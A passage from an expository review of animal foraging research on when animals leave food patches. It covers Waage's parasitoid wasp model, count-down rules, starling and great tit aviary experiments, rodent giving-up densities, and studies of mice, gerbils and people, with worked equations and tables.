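Waage then let twelve wasps lay one egg as soon as they entered a patch with the middle scent, and removed the hosts. The average first visit rose from 12.8 minutes to about 22. In separate trials with another six wasps, Waage removed the scent immediately after they laid an egg or merely probed. They didn't search for longer after laying an egg than after probing, which suggests that laying an egg prolongs a visit by maintaining the response to the scent. However, six wasps is a small sample for showing that an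 effect is absent.

### The rule as an equation

Waage combined these results in a simple model. The wasp has a tendency to stay, r, which after t minutes in the patch is

r = aP + (I₁ + I₂ + …) − bt.

P is the number of hosts, which the wasp senses through the scent, and a converts it into a starting tendency. The tendency fades by b units per minute. Each egg adds an increment I, which is small if the wasp has only just laid another egg and grows to a fixed maximum as the gap between eggs gets longer. The wasp leaves when r falls to a threshold. If the threshold is zero, the length of the visit is

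T = (aP + I₁ + I₂ + …) / b.

The following run uses invented settings. Each host adds one unit to the wasp's starting tendency to stay, which fades by one unit per minute. Each egg laid adds one unit for every minute since the last egg, up to three, and the first egg adds three. The rich patch has ten hosts and the poor one has four.

| Event | Rich patch: minute | Rich patch: tendency | Poor patch: minute | Poor patch: tendency |
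| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Egg 1 | 1 | 9, rising to 12 | 2 | 2, rising to 5 |
| Egg 2 | 2 | 11, rising to 12 | 6 | 1, rising to 4 |
| Egg 3 | 4 | 10, rising to 12 | | |
| Egg 4 | 7 | 9, rising to 12 | | |
| Egg 5 | 12 | 7, rising to 10 | | |
| Egg 6 | 19 | 3, rising to 6 | | |
| Departure | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

As long as a wasp lays an egg at least every three minutes, each egg restores the wasp's tendency to stay to its level after the previous egg. Once the gaps grow longer, the tendency falls from egg to egg, and the wasp eventually leaves without counting its eggs or comparing the patch with any other.

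In the rich patch, the wasp waits seven minutes between its fifth and sixth eggs, but it leaves six minutes after the sixth. A forager with a fixed giving-up time could not do this, because if six minutes without laying an egg were enough to make it leave, it would have left before laying the sixth.

Waage found the same pattern in real wasps. In an experiment with patches of 1, 4, 8 or 16 caterpillars, many wasps left after a gap shorter than one they had already waited out. This is good evidence against a fixed giving-up time and suggests that the wasp's state depends on its whole visit so far. The wasps stayed longer in richer patches. Their laying rate in the last three minutes was nearly the same across patches, except perhaps those with a single host, as the marginal value theorem prescribes.

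The evidence for the details of the increment is weaker. As the model implies, wasps that laid five eggs about three minutes apart stayed longer than wasps that laid five in quick succession, at 35 minutes on average compared with 23. But this is when a wasp counts as gone after a minute off the patch. The difference almost disappears if walking or flying off the patch for 14 seconds counts as leaving.

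### Little sign of a learned average

A wasp with this rule might still adjust it to the habitat. If the wasp kept a running average of its success, it should stay longer in a patch after visiting a poor one than after a rich one. Waage timed wasps in a patch of 4 hosts after they had left a patch with 1, 4, 8 or 16 hosts. Visits were about equally long after patches of 1, 8 and 16 hosts, but much shorter after another patch of 4.

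A longer experiment gave a similar result. Fourteen wasps searched for about two hours in a cage with six patches: two with one host, two with four and two with eight. Their first visits to the first patch of each kind lasted 3.8, 13.0 and 21.7 minutes on average. They stayed 1.4, 4.8 and 10.2 minutes in the second patch of the same kind.

Waage's explanation was habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. The wasp gets used to one strength of scent and responds fully again to a different one. In nature, this might help it avoid patches it has already used. Habituation does not give the wasp an estimate of how rich the habitat is, although the visits varied so much that a weak effect of past success could have gone unnoticed.

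### The same wasp with the opposite rule

Two decades later, Driessen and Bernstein studied the same species and found that laying an egg made a wasp more likely to leave (*Patch departure mechanisms and optimal host exploitation in an insect parasitoid*, 1999). Biologists call this a count-down rule. In 2006, a third group found that egg-laying had no effect. Wajnberg's tables list the first result under the wasp's old name and the other two under its new one, so a reader could easily mistake them for results from different species.

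One proposed explanation depends on what the wasp knows on arrival. Driessen and Bernstein objected that in Waage's model the wasp learns patch quality twice, from the scent and again from laying eggs. If the scent accurately shows how many hosts there are, the wasp learns nothing new about the patch by finding one, and each find should reduce its tendency to stay. An increase makes sense if the scent is unreliable.

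How hosts are spread out matters for the same reason. Waage's wasps came from a laboratory culture several years old, and the species is best known from granaries, where caterpillars can be abundant. Its wild ancestors probably searched fallen fruit under trees, where hosts live in small, scattered patches. Waage asked which setting had shaped the behaviour. Small patches with similar numbers of hosts would favour a count-down.

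The number of eggs a wasp should lay before leaving a fruit depends on travel time. Suppose every fruit holds two caterpillars, and a wasp takes 5 minutes on average to find the first and another 10 to find the second. If the next fruit is 3 minutes away, a wasp that leaves after one egg lays 7.5 eggs per hour, and one that stays for both lays 6.7. If the journey takes 10 minutes, the rates are 4 and 4.8. A wasp should therefore leave after the first egg only when journeys take less than 5 minutes.

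Driessen and Bernstein tested their rule in a simulation of a habitat where the distribution of hosts was known. Wajnberg reports that the rule the wasps used led them to behave as the marginal value theorem predicts. This supports the count-down as a good rule for that habitat, but doesn't explain why wasps of one species gave opposite results in different laboratories. The strains or the procedures may have differed. The tiny wasp *Anaphes victus*, which lays in the eggs of other insects, also followed an incremental rule in some experiments and a count-down in others.

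### Dozens of species

Wajnberg's review covers the experiments published up to 2006. About twenty species stayed longer in patches with more hosts, five showed no effect, and none stayed for less time. Researchers also tested five species by holding the wasps captive for different lengths of time between patches, instead of letting them travel. After longer waits, four of the five species stayed longer in the next patch.

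Since almost any sensible rule would produce these trends, researchers have to measure the effect of each egg to find out which rule a species uses. Waage's equation is poorly suited to this because the predicted visit length stays the same if a, b and every I double. Researchers therefore cannot use visit lengths to work out how fast the tendency fades.

Most researchers therefore use a statistical method called the Cox model. It estimates the chance that a wasp leaves in the next moment, given that it is still there, and how much each event multiplies that chance. A multiplier below 1 means the event prolongs the stay. The method also handles visits that the experimenter cut short.

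In Wajnberg's list, each egg laid or host encountered prolonged the wasp's stay in 16 entries and shortened it in 13, and some species appear in both groups. In theory, the difference should depend on how hosts are distributed, but nobody had good data on host distribution for most of these species. Wajnberg accepts that this explanation is hard to check, so Gould and Lewontin's complaint about untested stories could apply to it.

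The wasp *Encarsia formosa* lays its eggs in young whiteflies. In field data from the wasp's region of origin, Burger, Huang and colleagues (2006, *Flexible Use of Patch-Leaving Mechanisms in a Parasitoid Wasp*) found that whiteflies were clumped at several spatial scales, but that most infested leaves probably held only one. Finding a whitefly may therefore be a reason to leave the leaf but stay on the plant. Whether theory predicts an increment or a count-down depends on whether the biologist treats the plant or the leaf as the patch.

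Some wasps switch rules depending on circumstances. The aphid parasitoid *Aphidius rhopalosiphi* starts with an incremental rule and switches to a count-down rule as it runs out of eggs. *Cotesia glomerata*, which attacks cabbage caterpillars, has a fairly elaborate rule, but *Patch exploitation by the parasitoids Cotesia rubecula and Cotesia glomerata* reports that the wasp switched to the simpler rule of a specialist relative where a less preferred host was present.

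Male wasps looking for mates may use a similar mechanism. In *When Parasitoid Males Make Decisions* (2012), Dufour, Louâpre and colleagues made a patch by tethering two virgin *Asobara tabida* females by a hair, and watched 16 males. Mating with a virgin cut a male's momentary chance of leaving to about 2 percent of its previous value, while mating again with the same female had no detectable effect. Females of this species also stay longer after finding a host.

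### Are patches equally profitable when the wasp leaves?

A stricter test of the marginal value theorem is whether wasps leave good and bad patches at the same level of profitability. Wajnberg counted only two studies that had tested this, and found that *Trichogramma brassicae* did so but *Anaphes victus* did not. That count seems too low, since Waage had compared final egg-laying rates in the 1970s, and Hubbard and Cook (1978), in *Optimal foraging by parasitoid wasps*, reported encouraging agreement between their model and the final rates at which wasps met unused hosts.

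The most detailed of these experiments used *Trichogramma*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs inside moth eggs. Wajnberg, Fauvergue and Pons (2000), in *Patch leaving decision rules and the Marginal Value Theorem*, gave each of 121 females a grid of nine moth eggs. Nine, six, three or none of these were healthy, and another wasp had laid in the rest the day before. Females stayed longer on grids with more healthy eggs, and their rate of producing offspring in their last five minutes there did not differ significantly between grids.

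Each egg laid in a healthy host multiplied the momentary chance of leaving by 0.78, so three eggs cut it roughly in half. Rejecting a healthy host multiplied it by 1.22. In a simulation by Wajnberg and colleagues, these effects were enough to produce roughly the behaviour the theorem predicts. The effect of laying in a healthy host contributed most.

The pass is not very convincing. Many females produced nothing in their last five minutes, which makes real differences hard to detect. The females also left behind an average of 3.7 healthy hosts on the best grids, 2.7 on the next and 1.4 on those that began with three. If a wasp met hosts at random, its next host would have been healthy 42 percent of the time on the best grids and 15 percent on those that began with three. By that measure, the females left the best grids too early or the others too late.

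### How selection can choose the settings

The females in this experiment had never met a host before, so they could not have learned an average for the habitat. When they arrived, they already had whatever made them stay longer on good grids. The same is true of the wasps in Waage's first tests.

Natural selection can set such a rule without any wasp working out the best time to leave. A female whose tendency to stay fades too fast leaves usable hosts behind, and one whose tendency fades too slowly wastes time on hosts that are already parasitized. Both have fewer daughters than a female whose tendency fades at a better rate. If daughters inherit that rate, it becomes more common over generations.

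This requires inherited differences between wasps, which researchers have found. *Genetic variation in patch time allocation* (1999) treats the time a female spends on each patch as a likely target of strong selection, and Wajnberg cites it among studies that measured genetic variation in leaving rules within a population. Such variation is unsurprising if small departures from the best patch time barely reduce a wasp's reproductive success, because selection then removes them slowly.

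A comparison of related species offers indirect evidence of past selection. Among *Trichogramma* wasps and their close relatives, the species in which laying an egg hastened departure most were also the ones in which rejecting a host hastened it most. The pattern remained after correcting for shared ancestry, and Wajnberg concludes that it is adaptive. But a single change in the nervous system that alters both effects might also explain the pattern, and the comparison does not include how each species' hosts are distributed.

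Experience can also change a wasp's inherited tendency to stay. Waage found that wasps reared on wax moths stayed roughly three times as long on wax-moth scent as wasps reared on meal moths, though he tested only eleven wasps. In Wajnberg's tables, three species stay longer after visiting a poor patch, as expected if they learn the average quality of patches, while two do the opposite. Selection seems to have produced different mixtures of fixed responses and learning in different wasps.

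None of these tests shows that natural selection has produced the best settings. The theorem requires wasps to leave all patches at the same profitability, but that level must also match the average for the habitat. A wasp in a dish with a single patch has no such habitat, and biologists have rarely measured the habitat its ancestors lived in. Wajnberg notes that most, if not all, of the evidence comes from laboratories.

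### People in the wasp's position

Researchers can't directly measure a wasp's tendency to stay, but they can ask people to report their own. In *Humans and Insects Decide in Similar Ways*, Louâpre, van Alphen and Pierre (2010) had 80 volunteers search a virtual meadow for half an hour. The meadow contained 40 domes with 49 chests in each, and some chests held a green sphere. After opening each chest, the volunteers typed a number from 0 to 9 to show how much they wanted to stay in that dome.

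The researchers fitted a version of Waage's equation to these ratings, adding an effect for empty chests. The fit, judged partly by eye, was good or acceptable for 68 of the 80 players. Motivation faded with time, rose with each sphere and fell with each empty chest. The data only weakly supported Waage's idea that a find raises motivation more after a long gap, since the length of the gap explained 6 percent of the variation in the size of the increases.

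Louâpre and colleagues also applied the Cox model to the players' departures, as others had done with wasps. Each sphere found multiplied the chance of leaving by 0.85 and each empty chest by 1.05, so about three empty chests cancelled one find. Unlike Waage's wasps, the players also adjusted to past success in the expected direction, leaving a dome sooner the more spheres they had found in earlier ones.

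The game had five versions, some with spheres clumped in a few domes and others with nearly the same number in each. Finding a sphere should have made players leave sooner in the even versions, but it made them stay longer in all five. Louâpre and colleagues suggest that natural selection adapted human foraging to the savannah, where food was clumped. The experiment can't test this. The ratings might also have influenced when players left. Players had only four minutes of practice and visited fewer than ten domes on average, so those in the even versions may not have had enough experience to learn that the domes held similar numbers of spheres.

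## Great tits and starlings: experiments on leaving and sampling

Waage's wasps already had a leaving rule when they reached their first patch. A small bird visits patch after patch all day, so it has more chance to learn what its habitat yields. It will also work for food in an aviary, where an experimenter can set how fast a patch is depleted and how long it takes to reach the next one. From the 1970s onwards, biologists used this control to calculate the best length of stay in advance and compare it with how long birds stayed.

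### What makes a chickadee give up

In *Hunting by expectation or optimal foraging* (1974), Krebs, Ryan and Charnov studied black-capped chickadees, North American relatives of the great tit. They hid small pieces of mealworm in artificial pine cones in a large aviary, and each group of cones served as a patch. They wanted to test Charnov's theory against an older idea called hunting by expectation, in which a bird learns how many prey a patch usually holds and leaves once it has found that many.

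The chickadees' giving-up time, the interval between the last catch and leaving a patch, was the same for all types of patch within a habitat, and shorter in habitats where the birds caught prey faster on average. The birds met a long sequence of patches that all held the same number of prey, but they did not learn to expect that number. They did not seem to learn to stay for a constant time either, although the data on this were less clear.

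Krebs and colleagues took this as support for the marginal value theorem, which predicts that a bird should leave a patch when its current yield falls to the habitat's average. Where that average is high, the bird should tolerate only short gaps between catches. But later theory makes one of their results look less favourable. Where every patch holds the same number of prey, counting them is close to the best possible rule, so a chickadee that fails to learn the number could forage better than it does.

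The link between giving-up time and capture rate is also weaker evidence for a giving-up rule than it seems, because a bird without one could produce the same link. If a bird leaves at moments unrelated to its catches and catches something every 5 seconds on average, about 5 seconds will typically have passed since its last catch when it leaves. In a habitat where it catches something every 10 seconds, that gap will be about 10 seconds. Giving-up times that stay constant across patches within a habitat are stronger evidence, since a bird leaving at random moments would have longer giving-up times in poor patches than in rich ones.

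In 1984 Ydenberg tested whether great tits decide when to leave a patch by a number expectation, a time expectation or a giving-up time. The birds fed at an operant patch, a device that delivers food when the bird makes a particular response, so the experimenter could count the unrewarded attempts before a bird left. The tits made more of these attempts when the patch had started with less food. This counts against the simplest giving-up rule, because a bird with one fixed limit on failures would make the same number everywhere. It doesn't show which rule is right, because a bird waiting for its usual number of items would persist longest in a patch that couldn't supply them, and so would a bird that waits longer after recently experiencing longer gaps between items.

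Wild spotted flycatchers hunt from a perch, flying out to catch passing insects. Bateson (2003), in *Interval Timing and Optimal Foraging*, describes a 1977 field study by Nicholas Davies, who found that the birds moved to another perch after waiting 1.5 times the average interval between captures. If prey arrive at regular intervals and then stop without warning, the best rule is to leave as soon as the usual interval has passed without a capture, however far away the next patch is. A bird with an imprecise internal clock has to wait somewhat longer, or it will often abandon perches where insects are still coming.

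### Longer journeys, larger loads

Cowie's great tits searched for pieces of mealworm in cups of sawdust on artificial trees. An aviary is too small for long flights, so Cowie put a lid on each cup and made it either easy or hard to prise off. The time spent opening the lid stood in for travel time. The birds stayed longer when the lids were hard to open, as the theorem predicts. The lengths of their stays matched the predictions only when the calculations included the unmeasured energy use that Pierce and Ollason objected to.

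Kacelnik used real journeys in work published in 1984. A parent starling carries each load of food back to its young in the nest, so an experimenter can lengthen the trip by moving the food. Kacelnik trained wild parents to collect mealworms from a dispenser and varied its distance from the nest. He set the gain curve himself by making the bird wait longer for each successive worm.

Starling parents took larger loads when the nest was further away. Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990), in *Starlings exploiting patches*, report that the marginal value theorem accurately predicted how the average load changed with average travel time. It also did so in a 1985 laboratory study, where captive starlings "travelled" by flying back and forth between two perches. The captive birds ate the food themselves and the wild ones mostly gave it to their nestlings, so the result doesn't depend on who eats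 the food.

Angerbjörn, Hammarskiöld and Hynge (1984), in *Effects of distance in central place foraging in Starlings*, found that starlings feeding naturally also spent more time per visit at feeding places further from the nest. The observers could not tell how much food each bird brought back, so the study confirms the direction of the effect but not the predicted amounts.

Load sizes can also help to show whether a parent bird is maximising the food it delivers per minute or per unit of energy it spends. *The Loading Effect in Central Place Foraging Wheatears (Oenanthe oenanthe L.)* compared the loads predicted by each goal with the average loads of northern wheatears, another songbird. The birds' loads did not differ significantly from those that maximise delivery per minute, but were always significantly smaller than those that maximise energy efficiency. Parents with growing chicks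 may benefit more from delivering food quickly than from saving energy.

*Studies of foraging behaviour and time budgeting in Great Tits (Parus major)* (Kacelnik, 1979) describes aviary experiments in which great tits behaved close to the theorem's predictions when no intruders appeared. When intrusions became more likely, the birds changed their feeding in the direction expected of birds that also had to defend a territory. Only four males took part, and three of them behaved roughly as predicted.

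All this work calls for caution because the experiments used few birds and may not have matched the models they were testing. Dunning (1990), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, reviewed tests of patch models on birds and found that virtually every assumption he examined failed in at least some of the studies. *Gain curves in depletable food patches* reports that five ways a starling might search a patch are virtually impossible to tell apart from the gain curves alone, although they have different implications for when the bird should leave.

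### The latest journey or the average

In both starling experiments, travel time stayed the same throughout a session. A bird that remembered only its latest journey would therefore have behaved like one that had learned the long-term average. Cowie had suggested that foragers use a "memory window" of recent experience, but nobody had formulated the idea precisely. Cuthill and colleagues set out to measure how far back this window extends in starlings.

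Six wild-caught starlings lived in the experimental cages and got almost all their food there. Before each patch visit, a bird had to make either 5 or 60 flights between two perches, and a computer chose which at random. The bird then hopped on another perch to earn food. The rewards came after a total of 1, 3, 7, 14, 28, 54 and 106 hops, so each one took more hops than the last. Once the bird started travelling again, it had to finish the journey before it could feed, and the patch reset.

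The next table shows what this schedule yields for a bird that always takes the same number of items, assuming for simplicity that a flight takes as long as a hop. The rates are items per 100 flights and hops combined.

| Items per visit | Hops needed | Rate, always 5 flights | Rate, always 60 flights | Rate, random mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 25.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
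| 4 | 14 | 21.1 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 28 | 15.2 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 54 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 6.9 |

If every journey is short, the bird should take two or three items, and if every journey is long, it should take five. A bird that bases the length of its stay on its latest journey does the right thing in both cases. But when short and long journeys are mixed at random, that bird would take three items after a short journey and five after a long one, and do worse than a bird that always takes four.

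Both birds collect eight items in two visits, but the first gives up a fourth item that takes 7 hops on one visit and works for a fifth that takes 14 on the other. It makes 35 hops where the steady bird makes 28, and its intake is 7 percent lower. Once a bird is feeding, only the journey ahead should affect how long it stays, and in this experiment that journey was equally likely to be short or long whatever the last one had been.

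All six real starlings took more food when the last journey had been long, by about 0.8 of an item on average. Earlier journeys had no detectable effect. For example, the birds took 0.8 items more after the sequence short, short, long than after three short journeys, but a long journey in the middle of the three made no significant difference.

A planner that had learned how the experiment worked would have expected the same average journey every time, and so would have behaved differently. The birds had about three weeks of training and then 12 to 14 days on the final schedule, and the analysis used only the last six days. That was apparently not enough for them to learn that one journey did not predict the next, or to act on it if they did.

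The birds didn't rely on the latest journey alone either. They adjusted less than Cuthill and colleagues calculated they should have if they treated their last journey as typical. They may have combined the last journey with a long-term average, which would change so little between visits that only the last journey's effect would be visible. A running average in which older journeys gradually lose weight fits less well, unless the latest journey gets most of the weight. If the latest journey got half the weight, the one before should have had about half as much effect, or roughly 0.4 of an item, but the measured effects were close to zero.

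A second experiment, with six other starlings, tested whether the earlier result could be explained by the birds being hungrier after a long journey, with more room in their crops. Each item now took five hops, and after five items the patch gave nothing more. The birds took all five equally often after short and long journeys, which is evidence against a limit set by digestion. They also usually stopped hopping straight after the fifth reward, although nothing signalled that the patch was empty. When they did carry on, they most often made five more hops, the number needed for an item.

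This second result appears to support the theory, but it provides little evidence about memory. When every item takes the same work, the best policy is to take all five after any journey, so a bird should do the same thing whether it remembers one journey or hundreds.

### When a short memory is useful

Reacting to the latest journey would be sensible if travel conditions lasted for long spells. If a strong wind slows every flight for several hours, for example, the last journey is the best available guide to the next one. The bird is in effect living in a habitat with long travel times, so it should take large loads until the wind drops.

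Cuthill and colleagues worked out when this holds. Travel times have to change with the passage of time rather than with each trip the bird makes, and successive journeys have to be similar. A bird that stays longer after a slow journey then also gives conditions time to improve before it sets off. In the other three combinations they considered, the bird should respond to the long-term average. They also compared the two policies numerically over a wide range of rates of change, and partial tracking like the starlings' did better overall than always using the average. If a bird can't easily work out how fast its world changes, a short memory may be a good policy in general, even though it suited this experiment badly.

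Their other explanation was that the birds, which spent much of the day preening, singing or resting, may have treated each bout of feeding as something that could end at any moment. This would also favour tracking, but again only where successive journeys tend to be alike, and nobody had measured whether they are for wild starlings.

Green, in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory*, suggests that foraging experimenters should ask whether the problem is realistic, whether the animal is answering the question the experimenter is asking, and whether it matters what the animal does. The random journeys do poorly on the first two questions. On the third, the birds' choices may have made little difference to their intake. In the table's simplified version, a bird that takes four items after a short journey and five after a long one gets 98 percent of the best intake, again because the optimum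 is flat.

Cuthill and colleagues suggested using coloured lights to signal to the birds how long future journeys would be. This would also directly test for planning, since a bird that could use the signal should adjust how long it stays to the coming journey rather than the one it had just made.

### How long to try two feeders

Stephens points out that the basic patch model assumes a forager that is completely informed and does not use anything it learns while feeding. A bird that comes across two unfamiliar feeders, however, has to try both to find out which is better, and it gets less food for each hop it makes on the worse one. Mathematicians call this the two-armed bandit problem, after a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different unknown rates.

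Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor tested great tits on this problem in an experiment published in 1978, and Kacelnik studied it further in his doctoral thesis. The birds could hop for food at either of two places, each of which gave food after an unpredictable number of hops. They tried both and then settled on one. The researchers calculated the best moment to settle using dynamic programming, the same kind of backward calculation that gave the best leaving rule for clumped prey. The birds settled close to that moment.

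It would be hard for a great tit to do that calculation, but it may not need to. Consider a bird that hops on the two feeders alternately and commits to one as soon as it is d rewards ahead. If the better feeder pays with probability p on each hop and the worse with probability q, the chance of choosing correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + k^d), where k = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)).

If the session is long enough, the bird makes an average of d(2P − 1)/(p − q) hops on each feeder before it commits. The next table shows how much food the bird gets in a 200-hop session, as a share of what it would get by using the better feeder from the start.

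| Lead needed | 40% v 10%: hops before settling | 40% v 10%: share of maximum | 30% v 20%: hops before settling | 30% v 20%: share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 89% | 5 | 88% |
| 2 | 13 | 96% | 20 | 91% |
| 3 | 20 | 96% | 40 | 92% |
| 4 | 27 | 95% | 62 | 92% |
| 5 | 33 | 94% | 83 | 92% |

A bird that always keeps sampling until one feeder leads by three will sample twice as long when the feeders are similar as when they are very different. It should sample longer when they are similar, and this rule makes it do so without estimating how different they are. The optimum is again flat, so with the similar feeders a bird gets about the same amount of food whether it settles after 40 hops or after 83.

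A bird with a fixed lead also wouldn't adjust to the length of the session, so an experimenter can detect such a rule by varying that length. With 400 hops to come instead of 200, a mistake loses the bird more food, and the best lead for the similar feeders rises from four to five. Kacelnik varied this time horizon and compared two accounts of the birds' behaviour. In one they maximise their total reward over the whole period, and in the other they maximise the chance of a reward on the next hop. Their response to the horizon, and to how much the feeders differed, was closer to what the first account predicts. This rules out a rule that doesn't depend on session length, but the birds needn't be planning, because with enough practice at long sessions they could learn to wait for a larger lead in them.

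Kacelnik also simulated several rules of thumb and compared them with the real birds. One standard rule, play-the-winner, is to stay after a reward and switch after a failure. With feeders that reward 40 and 10 percent of hops, a bird using this rule makes 60 percent of its hops on the better feeder and gets only 70 percent of the maximum reward. It also never settles on one feeder, so the rule describes great tits poorly. Another rule is to always pick the feeder that looks better at the moment. A bird using it can settle too early, much like the bird in the table that needs a lead of one, which chooses the worse of the two similar feeders 37 percent of the time.

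Houston, Kacelnik and McNamara compared learning rules for this problem in 1982 and found that more than one simple rule could produce behaviour like the birds'.

Settling on one feeder is a good policy only for feeders of this type. Wynne (1986), in *Foraging in the Barbary Dove*, tested doves with two food sources that could each provide food again some time after the last reward. A source the dove hasn't visited for a while is then likely to have food waiting, so a bird that always uses the better source misses food at the other.

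## Rodents and people: a fixed rule or a learned estimate

Starlings fed for longer after a long journey, so experience shaped at least part of their rule for when to leave. Ecologists had more difficulty finding out whether mammals learn about their surroundings in the same way, because many small mammals feed at night and out of sight. They therefore began by weighing the food the animals left behind.

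### Seeds left in a tray

In 1988, Joel Brown described a way to measure the point at which a rodent stops foraging in a patch of food. An ecologist mixes a known weight of seed into a tray of sand, leaves it out overnight and sieves the sand in the morning. A rodent digging in the tray finds seeds more slowly as they run out, so the amount left, called the giving-up density, shows how far the harvest rate had fallen when the animal quit.

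Brown argued that an animal should quit when its harvest no longer covers the costs of being there. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, gives the rule as

H = C + P + MOC.

H is the harvest rate at quitting and C is the energy the animal uses to forage. P is the danger from predators, expressed as the energy the animal would give up to avoid it. MOC, the missed opportunity cost, is what the animal could gain by doing something else, such as looking for a mate or other food.

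Suppose a rodent forages from two trays of seed, one under a bush and one in the open, and collects 5 percent of the remaining seed per minute from either. Foraging uses energy worth 0.02 grams of seed per minute, and missed opportunities are worth another 0.01. The danger is equivalent to losing 0.01 grams per minute under the bush and 0.03 in the open. The rodent should quit the sheltered tray when its harvest falls to 0.04 grams per minute, which leaves 0.8 grams of seed. It should quit the exposed tray at 0.06 grams per minute, which leaves 1.2 grams. An ecologist can use the 0.4-gram difference to estimate how much food the rodent will give up for safety, without observing any predators.

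Nonacs reports that kangaroo rats and fox squirrels used trays less when danger or missed opportunities increased, as Brown's rule predicts. The marginal value theorem alone predicts neither effect. But ecologists can seldom measure P and MOC in advance, so Brown's rule can usually predict only the direction of a change, not its size.

In 1989 Thomas Valone and Brown used seed trays to infer how different desert species judge the quality of a patch. They compared how much seed animals left in rich and poor trays, which might start with 6 grams and 2 grams. An animal that spends the same time in every tray takes the same fraction from each, so it leaves three times as much in the rich tray. An animal that tracks its current harvest rate leaves the same amount in both. A Bayesian forager, which combines its finds with a prior expectation of what a tray holds, underestimates rich trays and overestimates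 poor ones. It therefore leaves more seed in the rich tray, but less than three times as much.

Other things can also produce the in-between pattern. In Nonacs's simulations, it appeared when the best patches were the most dangerous, or when foragers were looking for mates as well as food. Such animals "might appear Bayesian in their behavior, without actually being so". The pattern can also change with the setting. Nonacs cites an experiment in which kangaroo rats left equal densities of seed in the field, but in the laboratory left amounts that depended on how much had been there at the start. To find the procedure an animal uses, a researcher needs the timing of every find, because a tray shows only how much seed was left at the end of a visit.

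### Mice at two reward ports

*Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* describes an experiment in which eight mice ran back and forth along a track with a reward port at each end. While a mouse kept its nose in a port, it could lick up drops of sugar water, which came at longer and longer intervals. Once it withdrew its nose, that port stopped dispensing and the other offered a fresh supply. Sounds signalled which port was active and when a drop was ready, but not how quickly the intervals would lengthen.

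Each daily session used a track 1 or 4 metres long and one of four depletion rates. The flow fell to 37 percent of its starting value in 3 seconds at the fastest rate and in 24 seconds at the slowest. It always began at 2.5 microlitres per second, so a port could supply thirty drops at the slowest rate but fewer than four at the fastest. The mice stayed longer when the flow fell slowly and, to a lesser extent, when the track was long. Both effects agree with the marginal value theorem.

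The researchers then tried to predict the length of every visit. They tested three rules of thumb, each set to the mouse's own average: leave after a constant time, after a fixed number of drops, or after a fixed time since the last drop. They compared these with two versions of the marginal value theorem, one using the true depletion rate and travel time and the other using the values that best fitted the mouse's behaviour in each environment. The table gives the typical error in seconds (the root-mean-square error), first for sessions with fairly regular drops and then for later sessions when the same mice got drops much less regularly.

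| Model | Regular drops | Irregular drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant time | 4.88 | 4.92 |
| Fixed number of drops | 6.57 | 7.03 |
| Fixed time since last drop | 5.86 | 4.67 |
| Marginal value theorem, true values | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| Marginal value theorem, fitted values | 4.10 | 3.98 |

Counting drops did worst because it predicts the wrong trend. Drops come faster at a port that runs down slowly, so a mouse that counted them would reach its number sooner and leave earlier, but the mice stayed longer. A rule of leaving a fixed time after the last drop can't explain the effect of track length.

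The theorem with true values did no better than a constant time, mainly because the mice stayed too long at ports that ran down fast. Only the version with fitted values did clearly better than the simple rules. It describes a mouse that follows the theorem but underestimates how quickly the port is running down.

The comparison's setup favored the theorem, because each rule of thumb had one setting per mouse for all environments, while the winning model had new values for each environment. That model also predicts just one length of stay per environment, so a constant-time rule that could learn a new constant for each environment would fit at least as well. The result is good evidence against a rule with fixed settings, because no mouse could have been born knowing that day's depletion rate, but much weaker evidence against a simple rule whose settings come from experience.

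Better evidence for an internal estimate comes from differences between visits within a session. The researchers calculated the port's current rate of yield as an ideal observer would estimate it from only the times of the drops so far in that visit. When a lucky run of drops would have led this observer to overestimate the yield, the mice stayed longer than usual. With regular drops, the observer's error accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how far a visit departed from the session's average, compared with 3 percent in shuffled data.

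For the irregular sessions, the researchers built a model in which the mouse starts each visit with an expectation about the port, revises it as drops arrive, and leaves when its estimate of the yield falls below a threshold. With thresholds taken from the fitted version of the theorem, the typical error was 3.75 seconds, not significantly better than the theorem's 3.98. Fitting the thresholds to the mice as well reduced the error to 3.54 seconds, a significant improvement. The best version of the model used only drops from the current visit. The researchers conclude that the mice combined a stable expectation for the session with a quick estimate for the port they were at.

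An incremental rule with learned settings would also make a mouse stay longer after a lucky run of drops, but the researchers did not test one. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* reports that in an earlier experiment by Eran Lottem and colleagues, each unrewarded poke made mice more likely to leave and each rewarded poke made them less likely to. This incremental rule fitted the mice's behavior better than a model based on the marginal value theorem, yet the mice left when their current rate of reward had fallen to the average, as the theorem prescribes. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* also attributes the decision to a simple mechanism, a timer that each reward resets.

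Even a learned estimate doesn't require planning. Zalabak (2026) notes that an animal can follow the theorem by keeping a running tally of past rewards, and *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* lists monkeys, seals and plants among the organisms that behave as the theorem prescribes. The belief-updating model requires more than a tally, since it assumes that the mouse has learned how a port's rewards deplete.

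### Gerbils and people

In the gerbil study, 18 gerbils and 42 people did tasks with a similar reward structure. The gerbils poked their noses at two food spouts. The first poke at a fresh spout delivered food with a probability of 50, 75 or 100 percent, and each further poke multiplied the probability by about 0.82. The people searched a crowded computer display for targets such as blue circles, some of which earned them a cent. Each find switched off further targets, and moving to a new display took a few seconds.

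On average, gerbils stayed 14 seconds at the poorest spouts and 21 at the richest, while people stayed 33 seconds in the poorest patches and 46 in the richest. Both also collected more rewards in better patches, so neither was leaving after a fixed time or a fixed number of rewards.

A fixed giving-up time fitted all but one of the gerbils. An animal that always leaves after a set time without a find must have a limit longer than the gaps it usually waits through between finds. The half of the people who waited longest before giving up also met this condition, but only about a third of the others did. Because the test compares averages, an animal could pass it without having a fixed limit.

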